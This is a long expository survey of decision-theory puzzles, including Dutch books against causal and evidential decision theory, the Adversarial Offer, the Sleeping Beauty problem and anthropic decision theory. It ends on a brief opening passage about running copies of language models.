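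A private coin does help. If each copy chooses its box by tossing its own fair coin, q falls to 1/2 and each makes 50 cents on average. A biased coin also works if its chance of heads is between about 21% and 79%, which keeps q below 2/3. An EDT agent treats its own decision to toss as evidence that its copy will toss too, so it accepts the offer and profits at the seller's expense. A CDT agent has no reason to prefer the coin to whichever box looks better.

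#### Larger groups

A reply to *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* describes a similar game for a large group of CDT agents. Each agent says "Sensible" or "Exceptional", and those who say "Sensible" receive $1. Everyone who gave the majority answer then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2.

| | Most say "Sensible" | Most say "Exceptional" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Sensible" | −$1 | $3 |
| Say "Exceptional" | $2 | −$2 |

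Let p be an agent's probability that most of the others will say "Sensible". Under CDT, the expected value of saying "Sensible" is 3 − 4p dollars, and that of saying "Exceptional" is 4p − 2 dollars. For any p, the better answer has an expected value of at least 50 cents, so every CDT agent chooses to play. But exact copies all give the same answer, so each loses $1 if they say "Sensible" or $2 if they say "Exceptional".

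According to the reply, similar agents will tend to lose too, because they can't simulate themselves and have to estimate what the majority will say, and their estimates will be similar. With these payoffs, though, the organiser profits only if more than two thirds say "Sensible" or more than three fifths say "Exceptional", and loses about 50 cents per player if the group divides evenly. The reply accepts that the players may approach an even split after enough rounds.

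A similar puzzle in economics is the El Farol problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. A hundred people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. If they all rely on the same forecast, it will be wrong, because they all go when it predicts a quiet night and all stay home when it predicts a crowd. In Arthur's simulations, people used many different forecasting rules, and attendance averaged about 60.

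In the minority game, which the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, an odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Exact copies all pick the same side, so they all lose every round.

### When the seller is a copy too

A copy of the buyer can also make the Adversarial Offer. It already has the buyer's decision procedure, but to predict the buyer's choice, it has to run that procedure on the buyer's inputs.

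To do this, it must know everything the procedure responds to, such as the price, the wording of the offer and the buyer's beliefs about the seller. One overlooked detail can reverse the result, as happened with the twins' room numbers.

The seller must also finish simulating the buyer before it fills the boxes. This is easy if the buyer forms its beliefs about the boxes by a quick rule of thumb. But if the buyer tries to simulate the seller, neither simulation ever finishes. A seller with all night to prepare can win against a buyer that runs the same program but has only one minute to decide.

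As in matching pennies, the program as a whole gains nothing, so the sale matters only if the copies keep separate accounts or work for different people.

### How a causal agent might avoid the loss

#### Tossing a coin

A CDT agent with a coin that the seller can't predict could make 50 cents on average by letting the coin choose the box. But under CDT, tossing the coin never looks better than buying the more promising box, and it can look as good only if both boxes look equally promising. Even then, an agent can follow CDT and break the tie alphabetically, which keeps it predictable.

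A seller can try to punish coin-tossing by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss. This may fail, because a buyer who thinks she expects him to toss will assume both boxes are empty and buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suppose that she can watch him choose and removes the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing now causes a loss, so a CDT agent doesn't do it. He also knows that at least one box contains money if he doesn't toss, so he buys one as before.

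#### Looking for a stable choice

Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by its causal effects once the agent knows it will make it. None of the Adversarial Offer's three options is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take one box would rather have the other, and one who knows he will buy nothing should expect both boxes to be full, so he would rather buy one. If he can toss a coin undetected, choosing each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. But if the seller fills neither box whenever she predicts a toss, tossing a coin isn't ratifiable either.

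In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable but still defends CDT. His version of CDT requires a choice to look best by the agent's probabilities when it chooses, rather than those it had before deliberating. The buyer should therefore stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. If she can, Schwarz suggests that CDT may neither permit nor forbid any of the options.

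Exact copies are in that second position. They resolve their indecision in the same way, so they buy the same box and lose money.

Schwarz's approach works better where at least one choice is stable. His paper *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The agent trusts the predictor and will take the bet, so if it presses, it loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right. A CDT agent that starts out fairly sure that the predictor expects it to press will press. Schwarz replies that the agent should keep revising that belief as it deliberates, and settle on the best of the stable outcomes. It then doesn't press, takes the bet, and expects to gain about $0.50.

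Schwarz finds a case by Dmitri Gallow harder. An agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the one before. If the agent plans to swap, its current box probably contains the debt, so swapping is better. If it plans not to swap, the next box probably contains $100, so swapping is again better. Swapping is therefore the only stable choice for a CDT agent, which is certain to lose $60 if the predictor is perfect. EDT agents keep their box and break even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives CDT agents worse boxes.

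#### Being cautious

Another response is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. Suppose he thinks the chance of money in either box could be anything from 25% to 75%, and judges each purchase by the least favourable figure. At 25%, each purchase has an expected value of −$0.25, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better whatever the opaque box contains. The drawback is that he turns down two nearly opposite bets, even though at least one of them must be favourable. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair.

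Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, offers a related defence based on risk aversion and applies it to the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a predictor expected the agent to take one box, the other contains all $100. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Under ordinary CDT, at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, because the two together contain $100.

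Solomon uses a rule by Lara Buchak that starts from the worst outcome and gives less than full weight to the chance of doing better. One version squares that chance. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the predictor predicted it would take the envelope, and a 1/4 chance for each box. Then each box is worth $31.25 to the agent, so it takes the envelope. It would still take a box if it were sure enough that the predictor had predicted the envelope.

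Under the same rule, a box in the Adversarial Offer is worth 3p² − 1 dollars to a buyer who thinks it contains money with probability p. At p = 1/2 this is −$0.25, so the buyer declines. If the seller raises the prize to $5, however, the buyer will value at least one box at 5 × 0.25 − 1 = $0.25 or more, whatever the buyer believes about her prediction. The seller then profits on average if she predicts correctly more than 80% of the time. Risk aversion therefore protects the buyer from weak predictors, but a buyer whose choice is predicted by an exact copy would still lose the dollar paid for the box.

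### A game the agent keeps losing

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reduced the problem to a repeated guessing game. The player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a near-perfect predictor has guessed the player's answer, the player loses 1 point and faces the same choice again. If the guess is wrong, the player gains 3 points and the game ends. Whatever a CDT agent believes about the guess, it gives at least one answer an even chance or better of beating it, so it values playing at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point or more. EDT and FDT agents leave after a few losses, while Armstrong's CDT agent keeps playing and losing forever.

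However, this calculation covers only the next round. Suppose the agent expects that if it loses now, it will lose n more rounds before leaving. At even odds, playing is worth 1 − n/2 points, so the agent leaves at once if n is more than 2. If it expects to leave after losing this round, n is 0 and playing looks worthwhile. An agent that keeps playing forever must therefore expect, in every round, that it will stop soon.

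### A contract bought and sold back

Demski's Dutch book uses the difference between an act's values under CDT and EDT. A bookmaker sells the agent a contract before it acts, then buys the contract back for less while the agent is deciding.

Newcomb's problem can serve as an example. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. It then gives a full box a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Taking one box is worth $108,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. The rest goes as follows:

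1. The bookmaker offers a contract that applies only if the agent takes one box. The holder then receives one ten-thousandth of the amount by which the winnings exceed $108,000, or pays one ten-thousandth of any shortfall.
2. Before deciding, the agent values the contract as it would any other bet. If it takes one box, the contract is worth $88.20 on average. The chance of that is 10%, so the contract is worth $8.82, and the agent gladly pays $2 for it.
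3. While deciding, the agent uses causal values. Taking one box is now worth exactly $108,000 on average, so the contract is worth nothing. If it takes both boxes, the contract doesn't apply. Either way, the agent is happy to sell it back for $1.

The agent loses $1 whatever it does, and the bookmaker never has to predict its choice. The small stakes are meant to keep the contract from changing the agent's probability of taking one box.

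The argument also requires that probability to be above zero. An agent already certain of taking both boxes would pay nothing for the contract. Alex Mennen objected that the argument may fail once someone explains where the positive probability comes from. If the agent intends to take both boxes but sometimes takes one by accident, the contract has value only because of those accidents. An agent that sells the contract back when it carries out its intention, and keeps it when it takes one box by accident, is not guaranteed to lose money.

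Demski grants that the argument applies only to acts that still have positive probability just before the decision, but he thinks real agents are seldom certain what they will do. He also regards CDT as advice for any agent, including one that doesn't always follow it. Spohn and Levi would reject the example at an earlier step, because they deny that a deliberating agent assigns probabilities to its own acts. If the argument succeeds, Demski concludes only that an act's causal and evidential values should agree, not that EDT is right.

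### Offers on which EDT agents lose

EDT agents can also foresee that they will change their minds. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes Mary, who plays Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a 90% reliable predictor. Before she sees inside the boxes, taking one box is worth $9 to her and taking both is worth $2. Whatever she then sees, taking both is worth $1 more than taking one. Arntzenius compares this to a customer paying 10 cents today to change an order from orange juice to coffee, knowing they will pay another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. A careful customer could avoid the loss by leaving the order alone today.

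#### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius also devised a series of bets on baseball, which Wells works through in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and the agent must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win.

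An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whether it hears that it will win or lose its bet, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. It loses 70 cents a game on average. An agent that always bet on the Yankees would gain 70 cents a game on average, and Arntzenius held that CDT agents would do so.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong group of bets. Wells agrees that the comparison fails. Among agents told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and the others make $1. Among agents told they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose less. EDT agents do worse only when the two groups are averaged together, and they would not have chosen the Red Sox before hearing the prediction.

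CDT doesn't clearly recommend the Yankees either. If an agent has heard that it will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, it should infer that the Red Sox will win. It then wants to bet on the Red Sox, but expecting to do so suggests that the Yankees will win. Wells shows that both kinds of agent would pay a small fee to silence the predictor before the games begin.

#### A fee for not looking

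Wells constructs a case that avoids this problem. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for nothing or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which it will do and set a light:

- The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast was "free".
- It is off if the box contains the bill and the forecast was "pay".
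- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the box has these average values for an EDT agent, leaving out the fee:

| | Pay $3,000 | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

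Paying for the box is better news whatever the light shows, so an EDT agent that looks will pay. It can foresee this, and expects to lose $2,000 on average if it looks. It therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

The same fair coin fills everyone's box, so the EDT agent's poorer result isn't due to worse opportunities. The EDT agent would do as well as the CDT agent if it could commit in advance to taking the box for free, but a CDT agent that could commit in advance would also avoid the $0.20 charge on Monday.

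In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports Ahmed's reply that the two agents don't start in the same position, because each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference makes it unfair to compare their winnings, EDT's defenders also lose their favourite argument.

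#### Giving away the coin

Weatherson adds a game in which the agent's later choices are not in question. The agent sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has foreseen the agent's plan, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, every agent says "Up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses right and 400 if it guesses wrong. "Down" would pay nothing. After tails, the average payoffs are:

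| | Demon foresaw "Up" after tails | Demon foresaw "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent expects the demon to have foreseen its choice, so it compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". But its answers then reveal how the coin landed, so it never wins the 400 and averages 42. Gallow's version of CDT in effect adds up each row and favours "Up", by 74 to 66, while other versions favour "Down", as EDT does. An agent that always says "Up" gives the demon no information and averages 127.

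#### Paying for better news

An EDT agent may even pay for something that changes only what it learns. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), captors toss a coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, the prisoner sees a light that indicates the result with 90% accuracy, where red means tails. A prisoner who sees red can pay $1 to make any later light red, and then forgets the round. One version replaces the prisoner with twins who will certainly make the same choice.

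If the prisoner always pays on seeing red, the red light may result from an earlier payment, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Paying therefore lowers the probability of torture from 90% to between 50% and 90%, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar because the coin has already landed. The calculation depends on disputed rules for self-locating belief, which also matter for the Dutch book against EDT in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

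### What a loss of money proves

Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that people should obey the axioms of probability and maximise expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments but ignore similar ones against CDT. But a loss shows that a choice was irrational only if the agent had a better option, and CDT's critics and defenders disagree about how to compare the options.

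Schwarz would compare agents only when everything outside their control is the same. In Newcomb's problem this means holding the contents of the boxes fixed, which favours two-boxers. Ahmed would compare agents who have the same information when they choose, which favours one-boxers. Schwarz admits that neither side can defend its method without assuming its own theory. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow proposes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

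The Adversarial Offer is harder for CDT because the buyer does badly even by Schwarz's standard. With the contents of the boxes fixed, he could have kept his dollar, and buying loses him 25 cents on average. Unlike a two-boxer, he can't complain that the predictor left him nothing better to choose. This counts strongly against a CDT agent that acts on the probabilities it had before deliberating, but less against Schwarz's version, which never recommends taking a particular box.

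A certain loss spread over several choices is weaker evidence against a decision theory. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but doesn't think such a loss is enough to refute it. In a case based on Ahmed's work, a CDT agent makes two choices that together guarantee a $15 loss, although another pair would have guaranteed a $25 gain. Spencer treats the agent at the two times as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each choosing rationally from its own point of view.

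Spencer instead objects to CDT on the principle that a rational agent should prefer a decision in which one option is sure to pay $40 to one in which every option pays $35. But a CDT agent would rather take $35 than face the Frustrater, even though the envelope there is sure to contain $40, because it knows it would choose a box over the envelope and probably find the box empty.

Weatherson's game shows that average winnings can depend heavily on things irrelevant to the disputed choice. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the EDT agent would win more on average. But that prize is available only after heads, when every agent says "Up", and the theories disagree only about what to say after tails. Weatherson holds that comparing average wealth shows which theory it would have been best to adopt, not what to do now. Someone deciding which program to copy and send out to trade does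 have to choose a theory, and the best choice depends on which of these offers the copies are likely to receive.

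## Bets made when a coin toss decides how many copies exist

In the earlier bets, the agent knew how many copies of it there were. If a coin toss decides the number, each copy also has to judge how likely heads is, given that it exists and can't tell which copy it is. Philosophers disagree about the answer, and a copy's answer affects how much it will pay for a bet on the coin.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

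In the duplication version, a machine tosses the coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two identical agents in identical rooms if it lands tails, and nobody forgets anything. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) treats this version and the one with forgetting as the same kind of problem. In both, the agent needs a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which of several copies, places or times is its own.

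### Halfers and thirders

"Halfers" say that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2. The coin is fair, and she knew all along that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new. David Lewis defended this view in 2001.

"Thirders" say 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also argued for this figure. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday feel exactly the same, so Beauty should think them equally likely. And if she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Both conditions hold only if "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" each have a probability of 1/3.

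Lewis rejected the second step. He gave "heads and Monday" a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, so his Beauty raises her probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that this exposes her to a Dutch book. For example, on Sunday a bookmaker could buy from her, for $15, a ticket that pays $30 on heads. On Monday he could tell her what day it is and sell the ticket back to her for $20. She loses $5 however the coin lands. "Double halfers" avoid this by staying at 1/2 even after they learn that it is Monday.

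Counting correct guesses doesn't settle the dispute. If Beauty always guesses heads, she is right in half of the experiments but at only a third of the wakings.

### What each copy will pay

Suppose a seller offers each copy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The copies share one bank account and care only about its balance. Let x be the price of a ticket and p the probability a copy assigns to tails, which is 1/2 for a halfer and 2/3 for a thirder.

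A CDT agent counts only the ticket that it buys itself:

p × (1 − x) − (1 − p) × x = p − x

It will therefore pay up to p. An EDT agent expects any other copy to do the same as it does. If the coin landed tails, buying means that the account gains from two tickets:

p × 2(1 − x) − (1 − p) × x = 2p − (1 + p)x

It will pay up to 2p/(1 + p). The highest prices are:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
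| CDT | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| EDT | 67 cents | 80 cents |

Before the toss, everyone agrees that heads and tails are equally likely. If every copy buys at price x, the account gains 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads, so the average gain is 1 − 1.5x. The break-even price is therefore 2/3 of a dollar, or about 67 cents.

Tails should get extra weight because it leads to two tickets instead of one. A CDT thirder includes this weight in its probability for tails, and an EDT halfer includes it by counting the other copy's ticket. An EDT thirder does both, counting the extra weight twice, so it will pay too much for a ticket. At 75 cents a ticket, the account loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. A CDT halfer leaves out the extra weight, so it turns down tickets at 60 cents that would gain the account an average of 10 cents per experiment.

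The double counting gets worse with more copies. If tails creates n copies, the break-even price is n/(n + 1), but an EDT thirder will pay up to n²/(n² + 1). With ten copies, these prices are about 91 cents and 99 cents.

Armstrong notes that an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder generally make the same decisions, so an observer can't infer an agent's probabilities or its decision theory from its bets alone.

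### Turning a bad price into a sure loss

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers. It combines a bet on Sunday with another that the bookmaker offers each time Beauty wakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | $15 |
| Monday's bet | $10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A CDT halfer considers each of these bets fair and will accept them all if the bookmaker adds about a cent to the winnings. An EDT halfer refuses the waking bet because accepting it would gain $10 on heads but lose $20 on tails. A CDT thirder also refuses it, because a thirder considers tails twice as likely as heads.

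Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that an EDT thirder is open to a different Dutch book. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. Each time she wakes, she accepts a bet that wins $5 on tails and loses $20 on heads. She loses $5 overall whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 5 + 5). An EDT thirder considers the waking bet exactly fair because she counts the winnings from both tails wakings, which gives her a 2/3 chance of gaining $10 and a 1/3 chance of losing $20.

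Both Dutch books exploit the prices in the earlier table. Hitchcock's waking bet has Beauty sell tickets on tails for 50 cents per dollar of payout, and Briggs's has her buy them for 80 cents. In each case the waking bets lose her $5 on average, and the Sunday bet makes her loss $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Briggs also proved that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are safe from Dutch books of this kind.

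#### What the bookmaker may know

An apparent Dutch book against thirders depends on information that Beauty lacks. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that returns $30 on heads. On Monday, thinking that tails has a probability of 2/3, she pays $20 for a ticket that returns $30 on tails. She loses $5 either way, but only because the bookmaker doesn't repeat the second offer on Tuesday. If he did, she would gain $5 on tails. And if she knew that he made the offer only on Mondays, she would know it was Monday and refuse.

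Hitchcock prevents this by having the bookmaker sleep, wake and forget under the same conditions as Beauty. Hitchcock's own set of bets still works under this rule because the bookmaker makes the same offer at every waking.

#### Whose money it is

Armstrong objects that Hitchcock's and Briggs's Dutch books assume that the copies care about one another's winnings. This matters most in the duplication version. Suppose the original Beauty makes Hitchcock's Sunday bet and wakes on Monday. If the coin lands tails, a duplicate with its own bank account wakes on Tuesday, and the original gains $5 while the duplicate loses $10. Their combined loss is still $5, but the original no longer loses in every case.

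### Rooms of different colours

Beauty has exactly the same information at every waking in these examples, but not in Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, where a friend tosses a second coin to decide whether she will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The four combinations of the two tosses are equally likely at the start. If Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out only "heads, with blue on Monday". A halfer who simply removes that case is left with one heads case in three, and so lowers the probability of heads to 1/3, even though the colour gives her no information about the first coin. Some halfers use a different rule that keeps the answer at 1/2.

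Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a similar case to construct a book against EDT that works whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. She now always wakes on both days. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers two bets:

- On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket that returns $42 if the second coin lands "grey".
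- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that returns $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | $22 | −$20 |
| Bets on waking | −$24 | $9 + $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1 on average, so Beauty accepts it under either theory. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the case in which the rooms are black and then grey. The second coin lands "opposite" in two of the three remaining cases, so halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3.

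A CDT agent values the second bet at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if it buys in the white room, it will also buy in a black one, so it values buying at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4 and accepts. By the same reasoning it accepts in a black room, so it is certain to lose $2.

The EDT agent makes this mistake because it considers a biased selection of cases. Buying in a black room loses money only if the other room is grey, and an agent in a white room knows that this hasn't happened. It therefore counts the winning purchases in black rooms and leaves out the losing ones. Before the experiment, it could have calculated that always accepting the second bet loses $3 on average.

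Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will normally expect her to be kind to people on her right. One can also add to the example a brain scan that has shown Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't affect how she decides.

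The Dutch book also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes whenever there would have been a white room, and the other whenever there would have been a black one. If both are EDT agents, they accept the same bets and lose the same $2. Near copies can therefore lose money by treating their choices as linked after ruling out some of the cases in which doing so would lose them money.

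### A book against CDT thirders

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) constructs a book against the remaining group, CDT thirders, in a generalised version of the problem. Korzukhin takes this book and Briggs's book against EDT thirders together as an argument for being a halfer. Combined with Hitchcock's book, Korzukhin's is also an argument against CDT, because CDT agents can now lose whichever probability they use.

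Korzukhin argues that CDT goes wrong by letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. Because a CDT agent holds the other copy's choice fixed, it considers cases in which only one of two copies buys, even though it knows they will choose alike. This does no harm with simple tickets, because the other copy's ticket adds the same amount whether or not the agent buys. But it can do harm when one copy's payoff depends on what the other does. In the copy version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, for instance, a box looks worth buying only because the agent considers cases in which the other copy doesn't choose the same one.

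### Whether these losses show irrationality

Every combination of CDT or EDT with either probability is now open to some Dutch book. Either both theories need changing, or an agent can sometimes accept a sure loss without being irrational. The abstract of a 2023 talk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* takes the second view, describing another variant in which both CDT and EDT permit a Dutch book and arguing that accepting it is entirely rational.

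*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT in a similar way, using a game in which paired CDT agents can lose money by opening boxes. Given her partner's choice, an agent who left her box closed would have faced an expected loss of $15. On this view, the pair's loss doesn't show that either agent's values are inconsistent. This defence is reasonable if the agents have separate interests, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weaker for Beauty's copies, who all want the same account to grow. Conitzer makes this point about the twins in the coloured rooms.

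*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem, because Beauty's choice on one day tells her what she does on the other. This argument answers Hitchcock's Dutch book but not Conitzer's, which works against halfers who use evidential decision theory.

#### Betting a share of one's wealth

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to Hitchcock's book for a different reason. Someone who keeps making fair bets of a fixed size will eventually go broke, so a sensible bettor should size bets relative to their wealth. Abramowitz's Beauty follows the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. If she can bet on tails at even odds each time she wakes, she should stake a third of her money, which makes her wealth grow by about 9% per experiment in the long run. Always staking everything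 gives her higher average wealth but ruins her the first time the coin lands heads.

Beauty's best stake is the same whether she chooses it before the toss or on waking. Before the toss, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts two bets if the coin lands tails. On waking, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts only one bet. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that raise her growth rate will never accept a Dutch book.

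A halfer who judges each bet separately can still be led to lose money however the coin lands. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers to double her wealth on tails or take slightly more than a third of it on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers to increase her wealth by half on heads or take slightly less than a third of it on tails. She accepts every bet and ends up with slightly less than she started with on heads and about 11% less on tails. But a halfer who counted both of the waking bets on tails would refuse them. Like Hitchcock's Dutch book, the result therefore counts against halfers who ignore the link between their choices.

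### Deciding without the disputed probability

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders by not assigning a probability to tails after waking. It uses the 1/2 that everyone accepted before the toss, and asks which choice would be best if all the linked copies made it. The answer depends on what the copies care about. For the ticket that pays $1 on tails, the highest prices are:

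| What each copy cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A shared cause, or the total gain of all copies | 67 cents |
| The average gain per copy | 50 cents |
| Itself, including whichever copy exists on heads | 50 cents |
| Itself, as one particular body | 67 cents |

If the copies care about their total winnings, they count both tickets on tails, as in the earlier calculation. If they care about their average winnings, they count a gain of 1 − x on tails and a loss of x on heads, so they break even when a ticket costs 50 cents.

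Selfish copies are harder to analyse, because it isn't clear which copy counts as "me" on heads. Armstrong imagines two possible agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. On tails both exist. On heads only one does, and each is equally likely to exist. If Beauty counts whichever agent exists on heads as herself, she loses x whenever the coin lands heads and will pay up to 50 cents. If she cares only about her own body, she loses x with probability 1/4, loses nothing with probability 1/4 because she doesn't exist, and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so she will pay up to 67 cents.

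If a copy cares about the average welfare of everyone, including people who aren't copies, the highest price rises from 50 cents towards 67 cents as the number of these other people grows. It is about 57 cents with one other person and about 65 cents with ten.

Armstrong derives these results from three principles:

- An agent can commit its future copies to a choice, as long as they remember the commitment and share its preferences.
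- Details of how the copies came about don't matter if their options, payoffs and probabilities are the same. This extends the results to the duplication version, where nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment.
- Agents should choose alike in any two problems that offer the same linked choices and the same payoffs. Only the results for selfish copies need this principle.

A defender of CDT could reject the third principle, since it ignores outcomes in which the copies choose differently. Armstrong replies that even CDT agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow it. Armstrong's theory also doesn't give the probability Beauty should assign to tails, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants an answer to the original question.

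#### Copies that are not quite identical

For near copies, Armstrong uses what he calls a self-confirming linking. A linking restricts the joint choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true when both believe it. Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike. Both then cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they both believe they will choose differently, both defect, which makes that belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same.

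Small differences in taste can limit when copies can safely assume that they will choose alike. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 cents. The assumption is safe if the ticket costs less than 67 cents or more than 72 cents. At 68 cents, a copy that likes the colour would buy if it assumed that the other would too, but a copy that doesn't like it would refuse, so the assumption could be false. If neither copy makes the assumption, neither buys, so they still choose alike.

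### Planning before the toss

Oesterheld, Conitzer and several co-authors have since studied such problems as games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what it once knew or did. The best plan is the one that looks best before the game starts. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that such plans can be very hard to compute, or even to approximate. It therefore considers two weaker requirements, under which an agent has no reason to change its choice once it is in the game. One combines EDT with generalised double halving, and the other combines CDT with generalised thirding. The best plan always meets both, but other plans may too.

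For example, suppose Beauty wakes twice for certain and can press a button each time. She gains $10 if she presses both times and loses $1 if she presses only once. Pressing both times is the best plan. But a CDT agent that expects not to press at the other waking has no reason to press now, so never pressing is also stable. Never pressing isn't stable for an EDT agent, because it takes pressing now as evidence that it presses both times.

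*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents and teams should judge each choice by how it affects the result expected before the game starts. One advantage is that they don't need beliefs about where they are in situations they would never reach by following their plan.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) is about whether suitable self-locating beliefs could lead a CDT agent to follow the best plan anyway. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in box B. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money therefore values taking one box at $500,000 and the chance of collecting the extra $1,000 at only $500, so it takes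 one box. This reasoning is much less convincing if the predictor relies on a personality test, because the agent then has little reason to think it might be a simulation.

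## Experiments with copies of language models

Anyone with access to a language model can run several instances of it at once. The instances are near copies of one another because they use the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Researchers can put them in the same situation thousands of times and count how often they agree.

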